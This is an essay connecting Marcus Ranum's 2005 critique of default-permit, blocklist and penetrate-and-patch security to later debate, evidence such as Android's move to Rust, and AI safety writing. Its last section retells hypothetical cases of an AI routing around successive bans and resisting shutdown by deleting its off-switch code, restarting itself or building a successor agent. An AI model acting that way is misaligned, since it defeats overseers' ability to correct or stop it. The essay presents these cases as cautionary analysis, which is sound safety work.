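# Marcus Ranum's "The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security" and its lessons for AI safety

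## What Ranum argued in 2005

*The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* is an essay by Marcus Ranum, an American security engineer, dated 1 September 2005. In it he blames six habits for the state of computer security, at a time when companies were spending heavily on protection and attackers still kept getting in. The tone is rude and jokey, though he adds near the end that he means it seriously.

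A firewall is a program or device that filters traffic between a private network and the internet according to rules. A vulnerability, or hole, is a software flaw that lets an outsider do something the owner never meant to allow. A patch is a change the software's maker releases to close a hole.

Ranum had worked in computer security for about 20 years, he told Biancuzzi (2005) in *Interview with Marcus Ranum*. In 1990 he designed the DEC SEAL, by his account the first commercial firewall. He wrote two more firewalls in 1992 and ran the White House's email server in its first year. Others have called him the inventor of the firewall, but in Dark Reading's *Ranum's Wild Security Ride* he rejects the title as marketing, since he had combined existing ideas into a product with a manual and a part number. By 2005 he was chief security officer of Tenable, whose scanner, Nessus, searches machines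 for vulnerabilities, so some of what he attacks in the essay was his own employer's business.

### An old complaint

Ranum did not think he had discovered anything. He told Biancuzzi that most problems in network security were fairly well understood by the late 1980s, and the core of his complaint is even older.

In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out eight principles for designing a secure system. They credit one of them, fail-safe defaults, to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." A system should refuse everyone by default, and its designer should list the conditions under which it lets someone in. They reason that in a large system somebody will always overlook something. If the designer forgets to grant a permission, a legitimate user cannot get in and complains, and the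 designer fixes the mistake. In a system that works by exclusion, forgetting to exclude someone lets the wrong person in, and nobody notices in normal use.

The case against repairing a finished system dates from the same years. Multics was a large operating system, sold by Honeywell, that many users could share at once, and its builders had made security a goal from the start. The US Air Force wanted to process Secret and Top Secret material on it at the Pentagon. Two Air Force officers, Paul Karger and Roger Schell, tried to break in and published the results in June 1974. *Thirty Years Later* (2002) reprints their report with a retrospective they wrote. They reported using no more than 257 hours of work and $1,560 of computer time to get past an access check in the hardware, forge a supposedly unforgeable user identification, and read the password file. They also planted a harmless version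 of a trap door, a hidden way back in, and Honeywell unknowingly shipped it to the Pentagon.

Karger and Schell concluded that "patches", "fix-ups" and "add-ons" could not make the operating systems of the day secure. They thought Multics, however, would be adequate with improvements wherever every user held at least a Secret clearance. They called restructuring essential for open use, where some users might be malicious. The new structure would centre on a security kernel, a piece of code that handles every access to data and is small enough to prove correct. They also pointed out that a "tiger team" of authorised attackers can never prove a system has no holes left, even though it can find some.

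Honeywell corrected every flaw that the team had reported, but Schell (1979) writes in *Computer Security* that the team then broke into the new machine too, through a flaw that the corrections had created. He wrote of the "penetrate and patch treadmill" 26 years before Ranum's essay, and explained why he expected it to make no progress. New attackers tend to find new holes even after earlier teams have found all they could. Holes come from oversights in a hard design problem rather than from stupidity, so the people who write the fixes are likely to make oversights too. The designer also has to find every hole, because an attacker needs only one. Schell had an interest in making this argument, since the Air Force had recently cancelled its work on the security kernel, but the second break-in is good evidence regardless.

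Yurcik and Doss write in *Internet Attacks* that by 2001 manufacturers tested most software for security by waiting for someone to find a hole and then issuing a patch. They call this method inadequate and say it persisted because manufacturers saw no reason to pay for better testing if customers would not pay more for the result.

Ranum mentions none of these people. What he added was a list in which a working network administrator could recognise his own network.

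### Default permit

Ranum ranks his six ideas by how often he encounters them. The first is default permit, a policy that allows everything except what someone has listed as forbidden. In the early days of internet security, network managers would block three incoming services (telnet and rlogin, for remote login, and FTP, for moving files) and let everything else through. When someone found a hole in another service, the managers had to learn of it, decide what to do and block the service before an attacker exploited the hole. Ranum sees the same policy in the ordinary personal computer, which runs whatever its owner clicks on unless an antivirus program recognises it as harmful.

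His best example comes from a consulting job on an e-banking site. The site had a load balancer, which distributed incoming requests among several servers and could also redirect them by URL. The client wanted to use it to send known attacks to a dead address. Ranum persuaded the client to do the reverse. They listed all correctly structured URLs, and the load balancer diverted everything else to a locked-down server that held only images and "page not found" messages. This would divert new attacks as well as known ones, since neither would match the list.

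Ranum reports that the site "has withstood the test of time quite well". This is one consultant's account of one client, and he gives no count of attacks before or after. It is also a favourable case, because the people who run a bank's website decide which URLs it has.

The symptom of default permit, for Ranum, is an arms race: an administrator who is always trying to catch up with the attackers has left himself open to whatever he does not know about. The cure is default deny, a policy that forbids everything except what somebody has listed as allowed. He had sketched one for Biancuzzi that summer, for an office network of 150 computers. It takes five rules:

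- any traffic to the department's own server
- mail traffic to the company's mail server
- web traffic to the proxy that fetches pages for everyone
- database queries to the mainframe, for a list of named users
- nothing else

Bob's computer doesn't need to connect directly to Jane's, so that connection is blocked. A worm on Bob's machine therefore can't spread directly to hers, even if nobody has heard of the worm.

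Ranum claims in the essay that default deny is "not that much harder" than the alternative. Ten weeks earlier, though, he had told Biancuzzi that building a network around a real understanding of which machines trust which is hard work, and that very few people have the courage and patience for it. The five rules are easy to type, but it takes work to find out what 150 people actually need.

### Enumerating badness

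Enumerating badness means defending a system by keeping a list of known threats and blocking those. It is a special case of default permit, as Ranum says, because anything not on the list is allowed. He lists it separately because it is so common, with antivirus software, intrusion detection and several kinds of firewall all relying on it. He understands how the habit began, since there were once only about 15 well-known ways into a network, and a competent person could think about each one and block it. He estimates that harmful programs began to far outnumber legitimate ones around 1992.

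A typical antivirus package in 2005 knew of some 75,000 viruses, and Ranum had about 30 legitimate programs on his own machine, so one list was 2,500 times as long as the other. He adds, from industry analysts, that between 200 and 700 new threats appeared each month. Over a year that comes to between 2,400 and 8,400, which takes the list of bad things to somewhere between 77,400 and 83,400 entries. Someone has to find and analyse seven to 23 new threats every day, weekends included. (The sum is rough, because his monthly figure seems to mix newly announced vulnerabilities with new viruses.)

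Ranum gives no growth rate for the list of good programs. If he installed one new program a month, he would make twelve decisions in a year and end with 42 programs. The ratio between the lists would fall to under 2,000 to one, so the daily work and the knowledge of the person doing it matter more than the ratio. The owner of a computer knows what he has just installed, whereas the author of a virus tries to keep it off everybody's list.

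Ranum's solution is enumerating goodness, which means listing what the system legitimately needs and allowing only that. He argues that running only those 30 programs on his computer would eliminate spyware, viruses, trojans that give an attacker remote control, and attacks that run pre-installed code the owner seldom uses (SamT, 2010, *Easy Read*, a repost of the essay to a discussion group). His list does not include flaws in the 30 permitted programs.

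Ranum expects executives to object that a company's network is too complicated for anyone to know every program it depends on. He replies by asking how someone can be chief technology officer without knowing what the technology is doing. He concedes that no chief technology officer will know each program in detail, but says that nobody could plan for capacity or disasters without a rough idea. The rebuke is fair, but it leaves open whether a rough idea is enough to write a list of permitted programs and block everything else.

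Ranum had tried both methods himself. In 1994 he was writing a firewall that needed to check the system's logs and alert the administrator to anything unexpected. His first version looked for entries he knew to be bad. His second discarded entries he knew to be uninteresting and reported the rest, a method he named "artificial ignorance". It found faults and odd conditions he would never have thought to look for. Leaving an entry off the uninteresting list does little harm, because the administrator needs only a moment to read it, whereas a program missing from a list of permitted software will not run.

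The symptom of enumerating badness is a product that needs regular updates to its list or lets through a new worm. Ranum found that operating systems in 2005 had almost no support for the alternative, which is to allow only approved programs to run. He had tried the Windows XP Professional control for choosing which programs could run, and found that it was also built around listing the bad ones.

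### Penetrate and patch

An attacker who cannot run his own program can still look for a flaw in one that the owner allows. The industry's standard answer to such flaws was "penetrate and patch", which meant attacking the finished system, fixing each hole found, and repeating. Ranum writes this as a seven-line program in BASIC, a beginners' language in which the computer follows numbered lines in order unless an instruction makes it jump to another line.

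Line 10 looks for holes. If it finds none, line 20 jumps to line 50. Otherwise, line 30 fixes the hole and line 40 returns to line 10. Line 50 is CONGRATULATE_SELF, line 60 is GET_HACKED_EVENTUALLY_ANYWAY, and line 70 returns to line 10.

Ranum's joke program reaches the congratulations only when a search finds no holes, but that may mean only that the searcher was not good enough, as Karger and Schell had said about tiger teams. No line changes the system's design or ends the program. The result, in Ranum's words, is software "toughened by trial and error" rather than made better by design, and because programmers nearly always fix a fault by adding code, the software grows with each round.

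Ranum used to make the engineers he hired read Richard Feynman's report on the reliability of the Space Shuttle. Feynman had objected to NASA managers who treated unexpected damage to a part as a sign of a safety margin because the shuttle had come back safely. Ranum applied the same reasoning to software: "Unless your system was supposed to be hackable then it shouldn't be hackable." On this view, a security hole is evidence that the designers don't understand what they have built, and fixing the hole doesn't improve their understanding.

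His test case is Internet Explorer, Microsoft's web browser. If the method worked, he writes, "we would have run out of security bugs" in it by now. He guesses at two or three a month for ten years, which makes 240 to 360 patched holes, with more still appearing. The example raises a good question but is weaker as proof, because Microsoft kept adding features over those ten years. New code brings new bugs, so a steady flow of holes could come from a browser whose older parts were becoming more secure. The flow does show that patching was not catching up, which is enough evidence for a customer who has to use the browser.

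Ranum contrasts Internet Explorer with Postfix and qmail, two email programs that he credits with "amazingly few bugs". Their developers divided the work among separate parts and gave each part its own limited permissions, so an attacker who takes over one part does not automatically control the rest. Saltzer and Schroeder had also listed this principle, which they called least privilege. Ranum calls such systems secure by design, meaning that whole classes of flaw cannot arise in them or cannot do much harm. He writes that systems should be designed "with flaw-handling in mind" and does not ask for perfection.

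Ranum is harsher about penetration tests, which are paid and authorised attempts to break into a system in order to report its flaws. He argues that testers will find endless holes in a badly designed network and nothing they can make sense of in a well-designed one. He says there is no point in probing for bugs in Apache, a common web server, on a machine that runs a small custom program instead. Karger and Schell, who had done more of this work than most, were less critical. They held that such tests do find some holes worth repairing, but that a test that finds none proves nothing. Ranum's argument also assumes that the owner already knows whether the network is well designed.

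The symptom is a system that is always open to the "bug of the week".

### Hackers, users and haste

The remaining three ideas concern people more than machines, and Ranum no longer offers a neat symptom for each.

Ranum uses "Hacking is cool" to describe the habit of rewarding people who break into computers. Companies gave hackers stock options and paid them tens of thousands of dollars for penetration tests, and reporters called them whiz kids. Ranum compares this to getting rid of cockroaches by scattering crumbs under the stove. He cites Donn Parker, an early researcher into computer crime, who observed that remote computing let criminals act without being near their victims or facing them, so that "timid people could become criminals". If Parker is right, hacking is a social problem, and admiring hackers makes it worse.

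Ranum's second reason concerns defenders. A security professional who studies break-in techniques learns things that become obsolete once everyone has patched the hole, and ties part of their career to penetrate and patch. Ranum thinks it is better to learn how to build systems that resist attack. He predicted that the idea that hacking is cool would be dead by 2015 and hoped that "Good Engineering is Cool" would replace it, though he saw no sign of that happening.

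Ranum describes educating users as penetrate and patch applied to people, in which a company finds out what they fall for, trains them not to, and starts again the following week. He argues, as he did about Internet Explorer, that if this was going to work, it would have worked by now. Instead, surveys showed that a good share of users would give up a password for a candy bar. He asks why users need the education in the first place. If a dangerous attachment can reach an employee's inbox, the company is again using default permit. To avoid having to teach employees which attachments not to open, he would have the company hold back every attachment, delete the ones that are programs, and put the few acceptable file types on a separate server, where employees can log in and fetch them.

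Here Ranum made his other ten-year prediction, that users who needed educating would be out of the high-tech workforce or would be training themselves at home to keep their jobs. He thought younger workers would arrive already suspicious of fraudulent email. This forecast of better-informed users is odd coming right after his argument that a system should not depend on what its users know.

"Action is better than inaction" is the belief that installing a new technology at once is better than waiting and watching. Ranum divides executives into early adopters and "pause and thinkers", and says that far fewer of the early adopters build secure, successful systems. One pause-and-thinker's plan for introducing wireless networking was to "wait 2 years", then hire someone who had already done it at a larger company. By then the technology would be cheaper and other people would have run into its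 faults. Ranum told Biancuzzi that he himself had waited eight years to buy WiFi, and then got decent encryption for under $100.

Asking early adopters about a product is a cheaper alternative to waiting. When one of Ranum's clients was about to spend a great deal on a product without trying it out, he suggested sending an employee to a conference to post a note on the bulletin board. The note would offer a steak dinner to anyone who had used the product and would talk about it off the record. The client later told him that the $200 dinner had saved more than $400,000. Companies can't all follow this advice at once, because somebody has to use the product first and suffer from its problems.

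Haste also leads to more patching. In a list of lesser mistakes at the end of the essay, which SamT reproduces, Ranum includes the promise to put a system into service now and secure it later. He warns that people who make this promise can spend years on repairs because they would not spend days getting the system right.

Ranum closes the essay by asking why the rate of break-ins was not going down if the conventional wisdom was working. He makes the same argument earlier about browser bugs and about users, and it has the same gap each time. The number of attackers and machines worth attacking was also rising, and Ranum does not estimate what the rate would have been without patches, signatures and training.

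## How security professionals answered the essay, and how its claims have fared

The essay spread among security professionals within days. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2005) had linked to it by 9 September in *Marcus Ranum's "The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security"*, remarking that he didn't always agree with Ranum but always found him interesting. The programmer Jeff Atwood summarized it on his blog, Coding Horror, in *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*. He agreed with nearly all of it and thought Microsoft was already giving up default permit, since Windows Server 2003 came with features switched off by default. Programmers were still arguing about the essay online in 2024.

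Few critics denied that computer security was poor. They mostly disagreed about what someone with an existing network could do about it.

### Systems that somebody else built

Daniel Miessler, a security writer, called Ranum brilliant but said that very little of his advice was practical. Miessler argued that administrators look after software other people wrote, and barely have the power to get patches installed, let alone to have the system redesigned. If nobody patches the holes, the company loses money. He compared the essay to criticising the local police because nobody would need them if everyone were nice. He thought Ranum's ideas belonged in future products, preferably in programming languages and compilers.

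This complaint applies more strongly to Ranum's attack on patching than to his attack on default permit, because an administrator can write five firewall rules but can't rewrite Internet Explorer.

Default deny drew doubts on Dailydave, a security mailing list. Kyle Quest (2005), in *Hacking*, accused Ranum of building a utopia in his mind. He thought a list of permitted programs was worth striving for but "not achievable", and asked what would happen when somebody bought a program that wasn't on it. A consultant in the same discussion, Dinis Cruz (2005), in *Hacking*, liked default deny but pointed out that the owners of most fairly complex systems don't know what their legitimate traffic looks like. He agreed with Ranum that a chief technology officer ought to know, and called the industry's ignorance of its own systems a "collective delusion".

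Cruz also objected to security decisions that allow only yes or no, such as whether a program should run or an attachment should open. Whoever says yes carries all the responsibility, because seldom more than one or two layers of protection lie behind the decision. Cruz wanted many layers, each with only the privileges it needs, so that a system could survive malicious code running inside it. This design would limit the damage from a flaw in one of Ranum's 30 permitted programs, and it is close to how Postfix, which Ranum admired, already worked.

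Cruz even found a use for enumerating badness. When developers know about a hole but need two more weeks to patch thousands of machines, a signature that blocks the attack might take only hours or days to deploy, provided the attack looks unlike anything in normal traffic. Cruz recognized that the company might then decide the signature is good enough and never repair the program, although attackers may find another way to exploit the same hole.

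### Paying for a break-in

Two months before Ranum's essay, Gary McGraw argued in *Is Penetration Testing a Good Idea?* (2005) that testers should know a system's architecture and focus on its riskiest parts instead of probing at random. He also asked how a customer could be sure that reformed hackers would report everything they found.

Langner (2014) quotes Ranum dismissing a penetration test as an attack by an outsider who doesn't understand the system, on behalf of an owner who doesn't understand it either. The blogger raesene (2007) agreed with Ranum that the payment card industry's rules looked like a way to keep testers employed. The rules required every website that handled card data to have a test and a code review each year, unless it used a special firewall.

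Ranum and Schneier debated whether penetration testing is worthwhile in *Information Security* magazine in March 2007, but Schneier's side, *Is Penetration Testing Worth it?*, conceded a good deal to Ranum. Schneier wrote that a tester with enough time and money will always find holes. The customer gets a thick report but can't afford to fix everything in it, and if a break-in leads to a lawsuit, the opposing lawyer may ask why. He saw two reasons to buy a test: the customer will fix what it finds, or needs a frightening report to get money from the boss. He told everyone else that they could have the result for free: "You're vulnerable." One of his readers joked that both sides of the debate had called penetration testing an expensive waste of time.

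Other readers defended testing better than Schneier had. One wrote that it is useful to know if testers need 30 minutes to reach their target this time and 20 hours six months later. Another compared a test to a fire drill, in which a company learns how long it takes to deal with a new flaw. Neither use requires the testers to find every hole, so Karger and Schell's warning about tests that find nothing does not undermine either one.

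The longest rebuttal was *Why the "Pentrate and Patch" idea is not only great* (2008), from Errata Security, a firm that did penetration testing. It accused Ranum of describing only bad testing. It argued that if a tester guesses a password, the company should change its password policy and keep checking passwords, not just change that one. If a tester takes over a server through a memory error, the company should harden all its servers so that such errors are difficult to exploit. In Ranum's seven-line program, this would improve line 30 by making it fix whatever produced the hole.

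Errata Security also complained that "do it right the first time" is useless advice to people who don't know what right is. Some programmers still didn't believe that attackers could exploit certain memory errors, and demonstrating an attack was the quickest way to convince them. These are good arguments for testing as Errata Security did it, though a customer who files the report away gets none of the benefit.

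### Who should look for holes

Ranum also objected to researchers who look for holes in other people's software and publish them. They argued that publishing a bug forces the software's maker to write a patch, and that releasing a tool to exploit it forces users to install the patch. Ranum replied in *the network police blotter*, a column for system administrators, that this ignored the ordinary users who got hurt. When members of Dailydave attacked the "Hacking is cool" part of his essay, Ranum (2005) admitted in *Hacking's American as Apple Cider* that his jokes had probably left him open to nitpicking. He said he should have written that "hacking's utility to society is less than the damage it causes."

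Schneier took the researchers' side in a second exchange with Ranum, in 2008. In *The Ethics of Vulnerability Research*, he argued that security engineers have to think about how systems fail, and that they learn to do this by repeatedly breaking them. He said anyone can design a system that he himself can't break, so when a stranger shows him a design, he first asks what else the designer has broken. This is hard to reconcile with Ranum's advice to learn building instead of breaking.

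*Is Security Research Ethical?*, a post by Roger on a Microsoft blog, preserves part of Ranum's side of the exchange. Ranum wrote that people who really wanted safer software would improve programmers' tools and "fix entire categories of bugs at the point of maximum leverage". He added that the hunt for vulnerabilities had given software companies a way to lock customers in, since anyone who stopped paying for updates could expect a break-in within six months.

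In practice, supporters of outside research won this argument. One objection to the essay in 2024 was that software makers had been less diligent about security holes in their own products than Ranum's position required, and that the leading academic security conferences now publish work on breaking systems. His proposal about programmers' tools was much more successful, though its success took longer.

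### When patching pays

Errata Security argued that software never runs out of bugs because developers keep adding new code, and that ten years spent only fixing Windows 98 would have eliminated its bugs.

A toy model, which none of these writers proposed, helps show who is right and when. In it, an attacker has time to find ten of a program's flaws at random, and the defenders have already fixed a fraction *f* of all the flaws. Each of the ten is therefore useless with probability *f*, and all ten are useless with probability about *f* to the tenth power. The last column of the table assumes a better design, in which the attacker needs two working flaws to do any harm.

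| Flaws already fixed | Attacker fails, if one flaw is enough | Attacker fails, if it takes two |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 90% | 35% | 74% |
| 99% | 90% | 99.6% |

Fixing half of the flaws achieves almost nothing. Even after 90% are fixed, the attacker gets in about two times out of three. Nearly all the benefit of patching comes from fixing the last flaws, so patching is worthwhile when there are few enough to fix them all, as there might be in a small program that rarely changes. Design helps most when the number of flaws is moderate, as it probably is in a lot of real software.

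Defenders do worse when their patches add flaws. Say a program starts with 1,000 flaws, the defenders fix 900, and one fix in ten creates a new flaw. That leaves 190 open flaws instead of 100. The fixed share falls from 90% to 83%, and the attacker fails 15% of the time instead of 35%. If every fix creates a new flaw, the number of open flaws never falls. It also stays the same if a team fixes 100 flaws a month and adds 100 through new features.

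The least realistic assumption is that both sides search at random. If both find the easy flaws first, the defenders are more likely to have already fixed the attacker's ten, and patching works better than the table suggests. In Schell's experience, however, new attackers tend to find new holes, which suggests less overlap between the flaws each side finds.

### A thousand fixes a month

In 2026, AI gave penetrate and patch its biggest test yet. The journalist Brian Krebs counted at least 570 fixes from Microsoft in July and 974 in September (*Microsoft Plugs Nearly 1,000 Security Holes*, 2026). He reported more than 1,400 in October (*Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, 2026) and 1,093 in November, bringing the total for the year so far to over 5,100 (*Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*, 2026). A year earlier, Microsoft had averaged around 100 a month.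 Its previous record for a full year, set in 2020, was about 1,250. Microsoft credits AI with finding so many flaws.

Ranum could fairly claim that some of this supports his argument. Microsoft had been patching Windows for decades, and thousands of vulnerabilities remained for a better searcher to find.

The figures are also consistent with his opponents' view. An attacker with the same AI can't use a flaw that Microsoft has fixed, and a search this thorough might move Windows towards the bottom row of the table. The number of fixes doesn't show how far along Windows is, because nobody knows how many flaws remain. If patching is succeeding, stronger models should start to find fewer flaws in the same code. The drop from October to November covers only one month and could easily be noise.

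Krebs reports that Microsoft knew of attacks on only four of these roughly 3,470 holes when it released the patches, with two in September, one in October and one in November. The other fixes may still have been useful, because this count leaves out attacks Microsoft didn't know about. Attackers can also study a patch to find the hole it fixes, then attack anyone who hasn't installed it.

Installing fixes is now the slow step. Security experts told Krebs in September that many organisations were already struggling to test and deploy so many fixes, which takes more human work than finding the flaws. Ranum's program has no line for the customer installing a fix. *Patching is Not Security* (2014), from CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, describes a case where there was no fix to install. A worm discovered in January 2014 was spreading through Linksys home routers, and three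 months later the manufacturer still hadn't released a fix. Some owners presumably didn't know they needed one.

### Removing a whole class of flaw

Google's work on Android, its phone operating system, is the closest thing to a test of Ranum's proposal about programmers' tools. Much of Android is written in C and C++, languages in which a small mistake can let a program read or write memory it shouldn't touch. Attackers value these memory-safety flaws because they can often use one to take control. Rust is a newer language whose compiler rejects most code that could contain such a mistake. Google began writing new parts of Android in Rust and left most of the old code alone.

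The Hacker News (2025) reports that the number of memory-safety flaws in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to under 50 by 2024. In *Rust in Android*, Google's Jeff Vander Stoep (2025) reported that in 2025 they fell below 20% of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time, compared with an industry norm of about 70%. He estimates that Android's C and C++ code has had about 1,000 such flaws per million lines over the years. Google had found one in roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million.

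The ratio is 5,000 to one, though Vander Stoep claims only "more than 1000x". Even the lower figure is uncertain, because it rests on a single flaw and people have had less time to search the newer Rust code. Google also had no parallel version of Android without Rust to compare with. But a gap this size would remain even after a large correction, and there is good reason to expect a gap, because the compiler is designed to rule out this kind of error.

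The one Rust flaw was a buffer overflow in a library for decoding images, inside the roughly 4% of Android's Rust code where programmers can switch off some of the compiler's checks. Android's memory allocator places guard pages, which no program may touch, around large blocks of memory. The overflow ran into one and crashed the program, so an attacker could not have exploited it, and the crash helped Google find and fix the bug before release. Google had designed for failure, as Ranum and Cruz both recommended, and it also patched the flaw.

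Using Rust for security didn't slow the programmers down either. Google's engineers had to roll back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones, and spent about 25% less time reviewing Rust. Miessler had said that Ranum's ideas belonged in languages and compilers, and the Android team got its results by using a safer language, without first replacing all its existing code.

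### Training the users

Ranum argued that if educating users were going to work, it would have worked by now. He had no comparison group to test this. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that included one. Phishing means sending fraudulent messages to trick people into giving up a password or running something harmful. Over eight months in 2023, UC San Diego Health sent fake phishing emails, using ten lures, to more than 19,500 of its employees. It randomly assigned them to one of four kinds of training or to none. When employees clicked the link in a fake email, those in the training groups saw a training page and those in the untrained group saw an ordinary error message.

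Trained employees clicked less often, by 1.7 percentage points on average. The choice of lure mattered far more. In the untrained group, under 2% fell for a message about an Outlook password, while 31% fell for one about a change in holiday policy. Training made almost no difference to the result for the holiday message. Ho and colleagues also found no significant link between how recently employees had taken their compulsory annual security course and whether they clicked.

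One reason is that few employees read the training. More than half of the sessions lasted under ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive session were 19% less likely to fall for a later email, but Ho and colleagues warn that these people may have been more careful to begin with. So the trial is strong evidence against training as companies usually deliver it, but weaker evidence that people can't learn.

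It doesn't support Ranum's alternative, which was to quarantine every email attachment. All ten lures used links, so they would have got through.

### Two predictions for 2015

Ranum expected "Hacking is cool" to be a dead idea within ten years. In the copy of the essay that SamT posted, he was encouraged that spammers and fraudsters were adopting hackers' techniques, because he thought they would ruin hackers' reputation. He was right that crime would take over, and Cruz noticed in 2005 that attacks had already become a business. But companies kept paying people to break into their systems. Securosis, a security research firm, wrote in 2010 that penetration testing was "Not dead. Not by a long shot." In November 2015, just after Ranum's deadline, MarcB lamented in a reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN (*A new Mindcraft moment?*, 2015) that the essay's stupid ideas had "proliferated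 even more".

Ranum's other prediction was that by 2015 high-tech companies would no longer have to educate their users. In 2023, over 56% of employees at UC San Diego Health clicked on at least one fake phishing link, though hospital staff aren't quite the workforce he had in mind. The US health department recommends sending such tests every month, and selling them is a multi-billion-dollar industry. Both of his forecasts failed, and he was much better at explaining why training didn't work than at predicting how soon users would manage without it.

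## How AI safety writers came to the same argument, 2015 to 2024

Since the mid-2010s, writers on AI safety have made several of the same points about AI that Ranum made about computer security. They do not cite him, and no AI safety text seems to. They took much of their thinking about security from Schneier, who knew Ranum's essay and argued with him in print. LessWrong's *Security Mindset*, an index page on the forum where much of this writing appeared, quotes Schneier's story about a toy ant farm. Instead of ants, the box held a card for the buyer to fill in with an address and post to the manufacturer. Schneier found it interesting that the company would send live ants to anyone he named.

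The central figure is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. Unlike Ranum, who described networks he had worked on, Yudkowsky was writing about machines nobody had built, so he had to argue from how such a machine would choose its actions.

### What an optimiser does after a ban

Yudkowsky argues against enumerating badness using the idea of the nearest unblocked strategy. An optimiser is any system that searches for whatever scores highest on some measure. When someone forbids its highest-scoring option, it takes the best one still allowed, which is often a close variant with the same fault. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, his article on the reference website Arbital, explains this through the story of an AI whose programmers have told it to make people happy.

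At first the AI tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. As it grows more capable, it finds that giving people heroin would score better. The programmers notice the plan and subtract 100 points for giving people heroin, so the AI switches to cocaine. When they ban all the known drugs, it plans research into a new one. When they ban drugging people by force, it plans to build a separate machine to do it, then to pay humans to do it, then to advertise heroin. Once they have blocked all of these plans, the AI goes back to helping with the garbage. Later it becomes too capable for the programmers to edit, and it discovers that it could alter people's brains to produce their own opiates.

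A hypothetical example shows the same problem. Suppose an AI picks the highest-scoring option it is allowed to take. Options A, B and C are harmful and score 100, 99 and 98, while D is acceptable and scores 60. The AI picks A. When its developers ban A, it picks B, and when they ban B, it picks C. It picks D only after they ban C as well. If they had allowed only D, it would have picked D from the start.

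The two policies also respond differently when the AI discovers a fifth option:

| Policy | Fifth option is harmful, scores 97 | Fifth option is good, scores 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban A, B and C | AI picks the harmful option | AI picks the good option |
| Allow only D | AI picks D | AI picks D |

Allowing only D loses 20 points when someone forgets to list a good option, whereas forgetting to ban a harmful option results in whatever harm it does. Saltzer and Schroeder had pointed out the same asymmetry in 1975.

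A penalty is also weaker than a ban. If a harmful option scores 300, a penalty of 100 leaves it at 200, and the AI still prefers it to D.

Yudkowsky concludes that an AI should work inside conservative categories of approved strategies. This is enumerating goodness, and it is harder to do for an AI than for Ranum's computer. Ranum could list his 30 programs because he knew what he used the machine for. People want a powerful AI partly for plans they would never have thought of, and nobody can list those in advance. A category can include unforeseen plans, but somebody has to draw its boundary, and that is hard. Yudkowsky gives the example of "poisonous", a single word for an extremely complicated set of molecules.

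He expects the problem only when a system searches for whatever meets its goal, the world is too complicated for anyone to check all the alternatives, and the programmers can't state exactly what they want. Tic-tac-toe is safe because a programmer who bans the centre square can see that no other square is nearly the same. A chess program doesn't need endless patches because its makers can define checkmate.

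None of this requires malice. An earlier draft on LessWrong points out that the AI takes the next option because the ban has moved it to the top, not because the AI is secretly an evil genie. Ranum's attackers, by contrast, were people who wanted to get in.

Arbital's *Patch resistance* applies the idea to repeated fixes, and is the closest AI counterpart to Ranum's attack on "penetrate and patch". In its example, an AI deletes the code for its shutdown button because it can achieve more while running. When the programmers penalise that, it lets itself be shut down but writes a function to restart itself. When they penalise restarting, it builds another agent to carry on its work while it is off. According to the article, anything developers had to patch until it worked will probably "break hard" in a much more capable system.

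The article also describes a case from the history of AI in which the patching did end. Burglars and earthquakes can both set off a burglar alarm. Researchers using formal logic needed more and more special rules to stop a program from blaming a burglar for the alarm when it knew there had been an earthquake. Causal models, which represent what causes what, handle all these cases with one compact structure. This is an encouraging precedent, although the logicians had plenty of time for failed attempts.

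Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agreed in a comment on the first article that maximising something while ruling out bad solutions with improvised penalties "looks totally doomed". He therefore doubted that sensible people would build such a system. He took the argument to count against AIs that pursue an explicitly written goal, and thought it might not apply to other designs.

Unlike the AI in the story, chatbots don't have a written list of goals and penalties, but Isaac King argues in *Duct Tape security* (2024) that companies still correct them one bad behaviour at a time. Someone finds an unwanted answer, the company adds it to the training examples of what not to say, and someone else finds another prompt that produces one. King allows that a model might learn the general rule from enough examples, and claims only that this hasn't worked so far.

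King is more careful than Ranum about what counts as a patch. If a screw fails, an engineer can reinforce it, correct the simulation that missed the fault, or ask why a single bug in the simulation could cause a disaster. An engineer can always keep asking why, so King calls a repair "duct tape" only when it is obviously too narrow or when a deeper one would take little more work. A reader proposed doing all three: fixing the screw by the end of the day, correcting the simulation by the end of the week, and developing a sturdier method over the following months.

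### Ordinary paranoia and security mindset

Yudkowsky wrote directly about computer security in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a dialogue between Coral, a security professional, and Amber, a philanthropist. Coral begins with a program that accepts one kilobyte of input, which allows about 10^2,400 possible inputs. If 10^100 of them make the program misbehave, someone trying a billion random inputs a second would need around 10^2,291 seconds to hit one, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. But someone who understands the program might find one in an afternoon. Coral says the danger comes more from the search than from the enemy, because any process that selects for strange states can reach them.

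She then divides the skill of defending a system into two parts. Ordinary paranoia means imagining attacks and blocking each one. Security mindset is the habit of asking which assumptions a system's safety depends on and removing them.

Her example is a file of passwords. An ordinary paranoid hides the file, then encrypts it and hides the key somewhere else. Amber thinks this is safer because the attacker now has to steal two things. Coral asks whether seven hidden keys would be safer still. They would add little, because an attacker who has found a way to read the first two has probably found a way to read the whole disk. (The same point weakens the toy model of patching, in which an attacker who needed two flaws did much worse. That holds only if one flaw doesn't supply the other.)

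Coral's own solution is to store no passwords. The computer keeps a one-way hash, a scrambled version that it can compare with what the user types but can't turn back into the password. The system no longer depends on keeping the file secret. Coral would still protect the file as a second line of defence, but she wants one layer that should hold by itself.

Yudkowsky applies this to an AI that might improve itself overnight. When told that such a system was unlikely to gain power that fast, he replied that the designer shouldn't have to guess. The system should stop after a set amount of improvement and wait for a programmer's approval, and it should use new methods only after an operator approves them. If it instead kept going until an operator stopped it, the operator would have to be awake and react in time.

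This is default deny, which removes an assumption about speed but adds the assumption that the operator understands what he is approving. Cruz had already complained in 2005 about how much depends on the person giving approval.

### The client who filtered every attack

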